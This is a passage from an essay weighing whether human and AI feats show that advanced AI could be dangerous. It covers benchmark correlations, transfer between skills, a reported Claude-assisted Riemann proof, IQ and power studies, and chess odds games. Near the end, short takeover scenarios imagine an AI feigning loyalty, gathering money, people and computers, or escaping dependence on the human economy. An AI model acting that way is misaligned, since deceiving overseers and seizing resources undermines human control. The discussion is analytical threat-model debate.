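| Copies can work in parallel | People supervise several AI agents at once | A thousand copies would achieve a thousand times as much |

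Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to AI agents, manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's research staff run 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. But Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures how long the agents run, not how many discoveries they make.

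### Ten hours or forty-five years

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on how fast a machine learns. Suppose a person needs 10,000 hours to master a skill and practises four hours a day, 350 days a year. Suppose also that copies of an AI practise around the clock at human speed and pool everything they learn in one model, and that no skill helps with any other.

| Learner | Time for one skill | Time for 100 skills |
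|---|---|---|
| One person | 7 years | 714 years |
| 1,000 copies that learn as much per hour as a person | 10 hours | 42 days |
| 1,000 copies that need 1,000 times as much practice as a person | 14 months | 114 years |
| 1,000 copies that need 45,000 years of practice per skill | 45 years | 4,500 years |

The last row uses the amount of play OpenAI Five needed for the video game Dota 2. Developers can make up for slow learning by running more copies or faster simulations, which is how OpenAI fitted so much play into a practical time. A video game suits this approach because it can run faster than real time and always shows who won.

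Hostage negotiation suits it much less. The FBI's database has records of about 9,000 sieges. If each had lasted ten hours and been fully recorded, they would supply 90,000 hours of material. That is nine times the table's figure for a person, but less than a hundredth of what the copies in the third row would need. A model could practise on simulated robbers, but they may not behave like real ones.

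The table leaves out that language models save time by learning from what experts have already written, as Rainbolt did by reading other players' guides. Models also have the advantage that they can be copied, however slowly the original learned. A new copy of a trained model needs only a computer to run on, whereas Rainbolt's readers still have to practise for months.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives a small example of this breadth. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought a specialist might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. His team, who were not specialists in many of the areas, got comparable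 results in a day or two.

### Why AI test scores rise together

A model's rank on one test is quite a good guide to its rank on another, which would not be true if its skills were unrelated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models on 17 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. The median correlation between model rankings on two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

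Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed the scores of 19 AI models on five benchmarks as if the models were people taking an intelligence test. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variance in scores, compared with a typical 40% to 60% for people. An earlier analysis of 591 models, which Krakauer cites, put the figure at about 66%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that AI models have a stronger general factor than people do.

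However, researchers who test people usually compare them with others of about the same age, and the models in these samples come from different years. A newer model tends to be better at everything, whatever the reason. The following scores are invented:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 26 |
| B | 2023 | 26 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 80 | 86 |
| D | 2025 | 86 | 80 |

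Scores in mathematics and law correlate at 0.98 across all four models, but in each year the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. The correlation comes entirely from two years of progress in both subjects, which the developers could have achieved by working on each subject separately. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

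Krakauer also analyzed each period separately, using four benchmarks. The main factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from the year up to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four later ones. He suggests that newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved more on hard mathematics than on recall.

That would be an important change, but four models are far too few to establish it, as Krakauer accepts. With four models, the variance in scores has at most three components, so the largest would explain at least a third of it even if every score were random.

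Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a general component that explained about half the variance in a larger collection of scores. A much smaller second component, barely distinguishable from noise, separated models good at acting on a computer over many steps from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that leaned most toward computer tasks were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. In Epoch AI's view, Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this work had not made Claude exceptional at mathematics.

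Success at one skill may not go with success at another, even when the two are closely related. In the Street View tests by Mao and colleagues, success at naming a street, city or country correlated with success at finding objects (0.70) much more strongly than success at naming coordinates did.

### Training on mathematics alone

Correlations between benchmark scores, like those between people's test scores, cannot show whether improving one skill improves another. Finding out requires training a model in one field and testing it in others.

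In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason, and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. They also trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, produced gains in other fields too, but versions that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities.

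So training can transfer in AI models, and perhaps further than it usually does in people. But the other tests included science questions, programming and planning, which share much with mathematics. They don't measure whether practice at algebra makes a model better at calming a frightened gunman.

The history of AI also provides evidence on both sides. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet they beat programs that specialists had built for particular language tasks. Today's developers spend heavily on training material for individual industries. Epoch AI counts this as evidence that they can't rely on skills transferring from one field to another, but adds that they might be getting excellent transfer as well.

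### Monitoring at 79%, serving code at 25%

A model with many skills need not be equally good at all of them. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which measures how well AI agents do the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. Both figures cover August to mid-October.

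The agents were also improving quickly:

| Time a person would need | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase is not a reliable measure of ability. If they learned to hand over only what agents do well, success would rise without any improvement in the agents. If they began giving agents harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement. The gap between monitoring and writing code also has no human comparison, and people may find writing code harder too.

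Still, uneven skill matters for any project that needs several kinds of work. A project might need one monitoring job and one piece of serving code, for example. If success at one does not affect the other, the agents will finish both about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). If a human engineer reliably writes the code, the figure rises to 79%. A person who can do the one thing an AI does badly may therefore greatly improve their combined results.

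### Who did what in the Riemann proof

The most famous recent feat of AI was a collaboration of this kind. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running it through Lean's own checker and a second, independently written one, neither of which found an error.

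Claude had already attempted the hypothesis with much less expert help. In August, Anthropic announced a weaker result about the same problem, a by-product of that attempt. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of Claude vet its approaches. The people in charge did little more than tell it to keep going. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for any of those approaches to settle the hypothesis itself.

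Alpöge contributed preparation and direction. In the announcement, quoted in Borretti's *Re* (2026), he recalls secretly planning as a student to work on the problem decades later, and trying to learn every tool that might help. This time he had the idea of combining two quite different lines of thought from a simplified version of the problem, and guided the work to a setting where the same combination might succeed. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

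*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of Alpöge's examples. An argument by Sergei Stepanov already settled a related problem about functions. It relies on counting a zero several times at the same point, and there is no obvious way to do that with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain √X steps long, which is a thousand steps if X is a million. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he mentions tens of such moments.

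His timeline of the advances runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts with a result from OpenAI, a rival company, so OpenAI's people and machines may deserve some of the credit.

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* that current AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from a brilliant mathematician. Claude's failure in August gives this some support, though the tools had three more months to improve. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) is less sure how to divide the credit between Alpöge's skill with AI and his access to better models and more computing power, but suspects both mattered.

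Other results needed far less guidance. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Quanta Magazine contrasted 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, with the months Alpöge spent working with Claude.

The only detailed account of the collaboration comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. He gives Claude so much of the credit that he can hardly be exaggerating his own part, but he might be exaggerating Claude's. A better way to divide the credit would be to give other number theorists the same model and a similarly hard problem, and give Alpöge an older model.

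According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and few people know all of that well. Someone who has mastered four areas can combine them in six pairs, while a model that knows forty has 780 pairs to try. Most pairs will lead nowhere, but a model that can work through 650 failed ideas can try many of them. One system that knows several fields can therefore be more useful than several experts who have the same knowledge between them but seldom talk to one another. However, the fields in this example are all areas of mathematics, and a computer could check the result.

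### Predicting events and recognising authors

Forecasting is harder to check, because a forecaster can be right by luck. Mowshowitz recounts that when someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question as a hint that a proof might already exist. Human forecasters on the website Metaculus did not do well either. Just before the announcement, their estimate was still around 2035.

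Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Claude's answer would score 0.9995², or about 0.999, which is almost the worst possible score. But one forecast is a poor basis for judging a forecaster, and people share the embarrassing ones.

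ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test, includes many questions whose answers nobody knows in advance. In October 2025, "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at prediction, averaged 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101 (lower is better). The model did much better than someone who always answers 50%. Much stronger models have come out since, so the gap between the best model and the superforecasters may have closed.

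Naming the author of an anonymous paragraph might impress people even more, though statisticians have done something similar for decades. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace attributed the disputed *Federalist Papers* to James Madison, partly because Alexander Hamilton used the word "upon" much more often than Madison. They had only two candidates and long samples of each man's writing.

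A language model is trained on text by far more authors than any scholar has read, so it could in principle choose among thousands when identifying an anonymous writer. But its success rate would mean little without the number of candidates, because getting 90% right is far more impressive with 10,000 possible authors than with two. A fair comparison with human experts would also need unpublished texts, because a model may have memorised published ones. The test would have to remove names and favourite subjects that identify the writer too. Otherwise a model might identify a columnist from her opinions rather than her style.

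### One ability or thousands

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the breadth of current models. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and models are good at many things because customers want them to be and developers pay for the training. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

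Epoch AI had described Claude as unexceptional at advanced mathematics, but by November 2026 Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture in the subject. Claude's general ability may have improved enough to handle number theory, or Anthropic, which employs several mathematicians, may have trained it more heavily on mathematics. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what went into the training.

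The evidence as a whole suggests a mixture of general ability and separately learned skills. Models carry some of what they learn from one field to another, as the experiment on Qwen3-14B shows, which would help explain why models that score well in one field tend to score well in others. But if one general ability were dominant, a model should not be so much better at naming coordinates than at walking round a building to count its patios. Developers would also have less reason to pay for training material in one industry after another.

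The third premise of the argument from feats, that AI systems will be far more intelligent than the human performers, needs different support in the two worlds. In a contingent world, one system could still match hundreds of human specialists, and it could be copied many times. But each skill would come from training somebody chose to provide, so developers would have some idea of what to expect. In a deep world, a model could become extraordinary at something nobody had thought to train or test.

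Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that models have not seen and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual for them. Epoch AI also suspects that tests the top models do badly on attract more attention, which could make models look less general than they are.

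A developer could run a cleaner experiment with two copies of one model. One copy would get a large amount of extra training in mathematics, and the other would get the same amount on a mixture of ordinary material. Both would then learn a newly invented game, with the same number of practice rounds, and they would also learn a task involving people, such as negotiating with volunteers who have something to lose. If the mathematics copy learned both tasks faster than the other copy, and the same happened with law or music in place of mathematics, that would be strong evidence for a general ability. If each copy improved only at what it had studied and at closely related tasks, the breadth of today's models would look much more like a very large collection of separate skills.

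## Do the most intelligent people gain the most power, and where does more intelligence stop helping?

Even if a future model had one deep ability that let it learn any field faster than the cleverest person alive, we wouldn't know how much it could do with that ability. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, addressed this in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AIs design successively better AIs until machines far surpass people. Chollet argued that exceptional intelligence does not by itself bring exceptional power, and much of his case rests on people with very high IQs.

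### People with an IQ of 170

Chollet argued that circumstances, not the brain, limit how much a person can achieve. If the brain set the limit, he reasoned, the rare people with extreme IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote. He thought an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body today, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

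In a passage quoted in Mind Matters (2018), Chollet saw no evidence that a person with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact than a person with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had 124. Many mediocre scientists have the same scores. Roughly 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or more, and Chollet doubted that many of them would solve a problem a tenth as important as the one Watson did.

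The examples of Feynman and Watson are weaker evidence than they seem, because they don't account for base rates. About 500 million people (7%) have IQs between 120 and 130, 10,000 times as many as Chollet's 50,000. Even if each person in the smaller group were 100 times as likely to make a great discovery, the larger group would still make 100 times as many. So we should expect most great scientists to have IQs well below 170, even if a higher IQ helps.

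A better test is to follow exceptional children into adulthood, as the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has done with Americans who did very well on the SAT before they were 13. In a group of 320 whose scores put them in the top 0.01% for their age, 44% had doctorates by the age of 38, compared with about 2% of Americans. Even within the top 1%, children in the highest quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the lowest. This counts against Chollet's claim that ability stops mattering above an IQ of 130, although a doctorate is only a modest kind of power.

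The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts about half of Chollet's argument. He agrees that the individuals who changed history seldom did it by intelligence alone, citing William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs. He disagrees with Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace however much people improve their tools. Scientists use physics to build computers, which they then use to do more physics, so Barak expects progress to keep accelerating even without any single genius.

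### Earners, executives and politicians

The largest studies of whether intelligent people reach top positions come from Scandinavia, where the armed forces gave nearly every young man a cognitive test. Researchers can compare those scores with the men's earnings decades later.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the cognitive ability scores and earnings of 59,000 Swedish men in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*. Men with higher scores generally earned more, but among those earning over €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between jobs such as judge, doctor, accountant and member of parliament were unrelated to ability.

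According to Fortune (2023), the researchers concluded that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability". A levelling off in test scores cannot by itself show this, because ambition, charm or stamina could equally separate the best-paid men from other well-paid men.

The levelling off may also be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish data and found that average ability instead rose faster and faster towards the top of the earnings scale. Of the top 1% of earners, 29% were in the highest of the army's nine test bands. That band is meant to hold 4% of men, but it held somewhat more as scores rose over the years. Terviö called the reason for the difference between the countries "a mystery". One contrast between the studies is that his figures include business income, while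 the Swedish ones cover wages.

Terviö and two colleagues then added Norway, with over 350,000 men from each country. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports that the top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation above men with median earnings, and that scores again rose most steeply at the top of the earnings range. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any men with the lowest scores were among the top earners.

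Both sides therefore agree that the best-paid men are, on average, clever but not extraordinary. A moderate correlation between earnings and ability is enough to explain this, even if more ability always helps. If earnings rank followed a normal distribution, the top 1% would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.375, their average ability would be 0.375 × 2.67, or one standard deviation above the mean. Only the Swedish data suggest a ceiling, because the top 1% of earners there are no abler than the rest of the top tenth.

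We can learn little from any of this about the few hundred richest people. Terviö found that the statistics office had replaced nearly all the wages of the top 1% in the Finnish records with a single typical figure, so a billionaire and a well-paid surgeon would look alike.

Chief executives command people as well as money. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, compared Swedish chief executives with other men on three traits measured at 18: mental ability, height, and "noncognitive ability", which covers qualities such as leadership. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% on the three combined. The study covered 1.3 million men, so about 65,000 of them were in that top 5%, far more than there are large companies in Sweden. The executives differed most from other highly skilled professionals in noncognitive ability.

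In the 2014 version of the paper, Adams and colleagues found that large-company executives were in the top 0.2% for pay, and attributed less than a quarter of their extra pay to the three traits. They later described the traits as "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. Science Norway reports the researchers' suggestion that many of the cleverest people may not want to reach the top because they don't think the money is worth the pressure and uncertainty.

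The pattern in politics is similar. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2016) found that Sweden's municipal politicians were on average significantly smarter and better leaders than the population. But Sweden is a stable democracy, and its strong institutions prevent able politicians from simply seizing what they want. Records like these would also omit prison gang leaders, whose power comes largely from their position.

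### Why no chimpanzee has built a rocket

Defenders of the argument from feats can reply that, even if Chollet were right about people, the small differences between human brains can't show what a very different mind would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He points out that Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast, and he compares humans to cars of one make and model, with the same engine and slightly different ornaments.

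He supports this with genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, and half the population carried each one. Only one person in 1,024 would inherit all ten (0.5¹⁰), so natural selection could rarely act on the combination. Complicated abilities therefore have to evolve from parts that almost everybody already has. A genius has a better-tuned version of the ordinary human brain, with no extra parts.

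Chimpanzees also differ less from one another than they do from us. Yudkowsky argues that if the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee showed the limits of intelligence, nobody could have walked on the Moon. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that took three days to learn Go solely by playing itself and beat the world's best players. No human learning alone could have done this.

Yudkowsky is right that the range of human ability sets no upper limit for machines. The comparison with chimpanzees is less helpful for estimating how much power more intelligence would bring, because humans and chimpanzees differ in more than individual brainpower. Chollet argued that human intelligence is mostly stored outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ancient and modern humans are biologically much the same but differ in their knowledge and technology.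 A hunter 10,000 years ago had roughly the same brain as an astronaut but, like a chimpanzee, could not have reached the Moon.

Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate a culture, but they have built up far less knowledge. The human brain made it possible to accumulate knowledge over generations, and humans then gained most of their power by using it. Because brains and accumulated knowledge multiply each other's effects, it is hard to say which contributed more, just as it is hard to say whether length or width contributes more to a field's area.

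An AI would not have to repeat those 10,000 years, because language models start with much of the written culture that Chollet's jungle child lacks. That gets them quickly to the edge of what people know. Going further requires discovering new things, which may be slower.

AIs may also be better than people at working together. Yudkowsky cites an online chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in a forum with guidance from four chess masters. Large groups of people combine their thinking poorly because they can share ideas only through speech and writing. Barak notes that a simulated population of quite average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough, so an AI workforce might gain power through numbers and speed even if no individual AI were superhuman.

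The comparison also places chimpanzees, humans and AI on a single scale of intelligence, an idea Narayanan and Kapoor reject. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions such a scale too, because AI may do brilliantly at one task and fail at another that looks easy. An AI could then exceed us in some respects by as much as we exceed chimpanzees and fall behind us in others, and what it could do would depend on which respects those were.

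### A thousand times the precision, ten more days

Some limits would apply to any mind, however intelligent. One of the best understood is the limit on weather prediction. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error about its present state multiplies into a large error about its future.

Suppose that the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, and that the forecast is worthless once the error reaches 10°C. If the error at the start is e degrees, the forecast lasts this many days:

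days = log₂(10 / e)

| Error in today's measurement | Forecast useful for |
|---|---|
| 0.01°C | 10 days |
| 0.00001°C | 20 days |
| 0.00000001°C | 30 days |

An error that doubles every day grows 1,024-fold in ten days, so measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only ten days. A forecast for 100 days ahead would need an initial error of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰°C, which is far smaller than the fluctuations caused by the random motion of air molecules. Extra precision helps even less in the real atmosphere, because errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones. Today's forecasts become less accurate than historical averages after roughly ten days.

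A superintelligence could build better instruments and a better model of the atmosphere, but these would extend weather forecasts by only a few days. That is a limit on prediction, but prediction is often unnecessary. People build roofs without knowing whether it will rain next month. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be after a dozen bounces, so she keeps it near the flippers, where she can control it. We can also say that next July will probably be warmer than January without being able to forecast the temperature on a given day.

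Chaos can help someone steer a system, because a small push at the right moment can greatly change where it goes. But errors grow after each push, so the person steering has to keep measuring and correcting. An AI that lost contact with a chaotic system would soon lose control of it. Other people can also push back, and they need much less skill if they can react more often.

It is unclear how far this protects people from manipulation. Single nerve cells behave chaotically in some conditions, but nobody knows whether that makes a whole person unpredictable. The effects in the persuasion experiments could be modest because people are hard to predict, or because the models the researchers used were limited.

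### What nobody can work out from a coin

A mind can also run out of information. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky uses coins to explain how one way of reasoning can be more general than another, and the same example shows where better reasoning stops paying. Laplace's rule, an old formula for learning from experience, gives the chance that the next toss will be heads after M heads and N tails:

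(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives the chance of heads as 151/227, or about 67%. Someone who starts with no idea how biased a coin is can use the rule to get close to the true chance within a couple of hundred tosses.

Suppose a coin comes up heads 73% of the time, and past tosses reveal nothing else about the next one. Anyone who always guesses heads will be right 73% of the time. A superintelligence that saw only the record of tosses would do no better, so someone who can tally the tosses gets nearly all the benefit of thinking. Now suppose the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. Laplace's rule, which uses only the counts of heads and tails, will keep putting the chance of heads close to 50%, while a child who notices the pattern will get every later toss right.

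More intelligence therefore helps a great deal when there is a pattern that others have missed, and not at all when there isn't. Both cases look like noise beforehand, so a less able reasoner cannot tell which part of her error comes from bad luck and which from a pattern she is not clever enough to see.

Scott Alexander's photographs pose the same difficulty, since o3 could tell that the photo of rocks was taken in Nepal but couldn't place the close-up of a lawn. Perhaps a better model could place the lawn from the species of grass and the colour of the soil. But if the same lawn could grow in Michigan and Oregon, the picture doesn't contain the answer, and any model would need another picture to find it.

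Narayanan and Kapoor expect many important tasks to be like the biased coin. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections, because they thought the remaining errors were mostly irreducible. Language models have since come close to the best human forecasters, but we should expect that whether or not there is a ceiling just above human performance. The prediction will gain support if models catch up and then stop improving, but steady improvement well beyond the best human teams would refute it.

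### Waiting for the patients

Even when an experiment could supply the missing information, somebody has to run it. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years. The scientists spend two of them thinking, and the other eight on four trials, one after another, of two years each. The figures are invented, but the proportions matter more than the totals:

| Change | Thinking | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
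| None | 2 years | 4 × 2 years | 10 years |
| Think 1,000 times as fast | Less than a day | 4 × 2 years | 8 years |
| Also choose the right drug first time | Less than a day | 1 × 2 years | 2 years |

Thinking a thousand times as fast makes the project only 1.25 times as fast, because the patients still take just as long to recover. Better judgement helps much more, because it avoids three failed trials. Thinking can't shorten the remaining two years unless the researchers find an earlier sign that the drug works, or can simulate the body well enough to do without patients.

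Yudkowsky accepts that such bottlenecks exist but expects them to matter less. He guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast while their experiments ran at the same speed, progress might be 50 times as fast. If the research plan stayed the same, thinking would have to take up about 98% of the time before the speedup. But he expects the researchers to change the plan and run smaller experiments that finish sooner.

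He also warns that limits on an AI's abilities don't necessarily make people safe. The speed of light limits what any AI could do but gives people little protection, just as a supernova's heat is finite but no protective suit will help anyone standing near it.

The point where more intelligence stops helping varies enormously between fields. Claude could use a computer to check a step in its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, without waiting for patients or working around missing measurements. It would be a mistake to infer from such a success that AI will advance medicine as quickly, or from slow clinical trials that it will advance slowly in every field.

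### A knight's head start against a grandmaster

Chess players have measured how much skill can make up for a lack of resources, which is usually a matter of opinion. Engines beat every human so easily in normal games that developers now handicap them by removing one of the engine's pieces, a practice called giving odds. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that learned chess by playing against itself, to play with this handicap.

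Some of the results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The outcome of Benjamin's match comes from Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), which quotes Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the engine. In the same online discussion, Kaufman announced that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, had just lost heavily in a series of fast games. Times are for the human player, and the seconds are added after each move.

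| Opponent | Engine starts without | Time | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | A knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 2 wins, 2 draws, 6 losses |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | A knight | Fast games | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | A knight | 60 min + 30 s | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Won 8.5 to 0.5 |
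| Strong players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | A rook | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | A queen, while the human gives up a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Lost 14 to 20 |

A master who loses a rook for nothing against another master would normally resign. In the queen-for-knight challenge, several other grandmasters tried for the $300 prize and failed before Xiong won it, and Xiong himself lost on the first day.

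The engine was already far stronger than any human at ordinary chess when it lost to Navara, scoring 30% of the points. Before it played Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, the developers gave it a network trained specially for odds games, and it scored 68%. Playing well from behind against a person is evidently a separate skill, which the engine had not fully gained from its strength in normal games.

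Thinking time is a resource too, and the ratings allow us to estimate its value. In the Elo system, a player who scores a share s of the points performs this much better than the average opponent:

difference = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

Playing without a rook in Jerusalem, the engine scored 22 points out of 31 (71%), counting draws as half. That score corresponds to a rating about 155 points above the opponents' average of 2166, so the engine performed at 2321. In fast games at the same handicap against some of the world's top 50 players, whose ratings averaged 2714, it scored 75% and performed at 2909.

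A player therefore needed a rating nearly 600 points higher to hold the engine in fast games than in slow ones. In a 60-move game, the slow time limit gives each human two hours and the fast one gives five minutes. Having 24 times as long to think made up for a rating gap about as large as that between a strong club player and a grandmaster. The figure is rough because the two groups were different people, and many in Jerusalem were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings.

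Leela Chess Zero explains that the engine catches up from a rook down by avoiding simple positions and creating ones so complicated that even a master eventually overlooks something. In Jerusalem, no player with a rook's advantage won with an accuracy below 97%, as scored by a strong chess program, and some lost with more than 90%. So the engine's extra skill works mainly through the opponent's mistakes. Against perfect play, no amount of intelligence would save a position that is a rook down.

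Practice also helps the humans. Xiong said that playing many one-minute games against the version without a queen had prepared him for the challenge. Other players have looked for openings where the knight-odds engine makes mistakes, and found that sharp, open positions give them better chances. People can learn the weaknesses of an opponent that plays the same way every time.

### What a chessboard leaves out

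Kaufman estimates that in slow chess games, an even match for the engine would be a player rated about 2600 if the engine plays without a knight, and about 2400 if it plays without a rook. Nobody can make a similar estimate for business or politics, because neither has an agreed starting position or a rating list.

Some of the differences between chess and the open world make things harder for an AI. A chess engine sees the whole board, knows the rules exactly and has practised millions of times in the conditions it will face. In the open world, an AI would have to act on incomplete information and would sometimes wait months to learn whether an action had worked. Its opponents could change the rules, call for help or switch it off.

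Other differences would favour the AI. Chess players take turns and know that they are playing a game, but an AI in the world could make many moves while its opponents made one, or while they still thought it was on their side. An AI could also reduce its handicap much more easily than a chess player can. A player who starts without a queen can get one only by moving a pawn all the way across the board, while a capable AI that began with nothing might earn money, hire people and buy computers.

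Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system could do if it had the means, from power, how much it can change its surroundings. A chess engine playing without its queen is just as capable but has less power over the game. They want people to control how much power AI systems get, for example by restricting what each system may access. Yudkowsky would object that capability is a way to get power. He asks why an AI that thought a million times as fast as people couldn't make a fortune on the stock market, or design its own biological machinery and stop depending on the human economy.

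The odds games give some support to each side. A more capable player can overcome a disadvantage that experts would once have considered decisive, but a large enough disadvantage, or enough time for the opponent to think, can still prevent a win. The games don't test the effect of computer help for the humans, because the organisers don't allow it. A grandmaster with an extra knight and an equally strong engine to consult would win almost every game.

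## What can these feats establish about the danger of advanced AI?

The chess games at odds are useful evidence because the organisers recorded every result, including the engine's losses. Nobody has kept such a record for the five people Expertium describes. Their feats can still refute claims that something is impossible, but they are much weaker support for predictions about what AI will do.

### One case against "nothing too weird"

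Trevor Rainbolt can name a country from its pavement, which most people would call weird, though he obeys the laws of physics. He is a counterexample to the argument, made by the sceptic whom Expertium was answering, that a superintelligent AI could do nothing too weird because intelligence is not magic. "It isn't magic" is therefore not enough reason to expect business as usual. The feat is an existence proof, meaning a single genuine case that shows something is possible, but not that it is common or how it comes about.

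Ordinary technology illustrates the same point without prodigies. A doctor in 1800 would have thought it impossible to see a living patient's bones without cutting, but hospitals now do it in minutes with X-rays. The X-ray machine may even be a better example than a human feat, since nobody suspects that editing faked the result. But it took generations of physicists and engineers to develop, so nobody would credit it to one person's intelligence.

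An existence proof shows only that what happened in that case is possible. Rainbolt shows that a person can do this after a great deal of practice. Since a brain is a physical system, he also gives us some reason to think a machine could do it. We hardly needed such a reason for two of the other feats, remembering a chessboard and drawing a skyline from memory. One commenter under Expertium's post wrote that practically everyone knows a computer can remember a chessboard or a skyline, and that the "magical" part is doing it with a human brain. Another reader wondered whether a computer could turn film from a helicopter into such an accurate drawing. Someone replied that panorama software already does a simple version of this by joining photographs. So people who are amazed by a human memory may not be underestimating computers.

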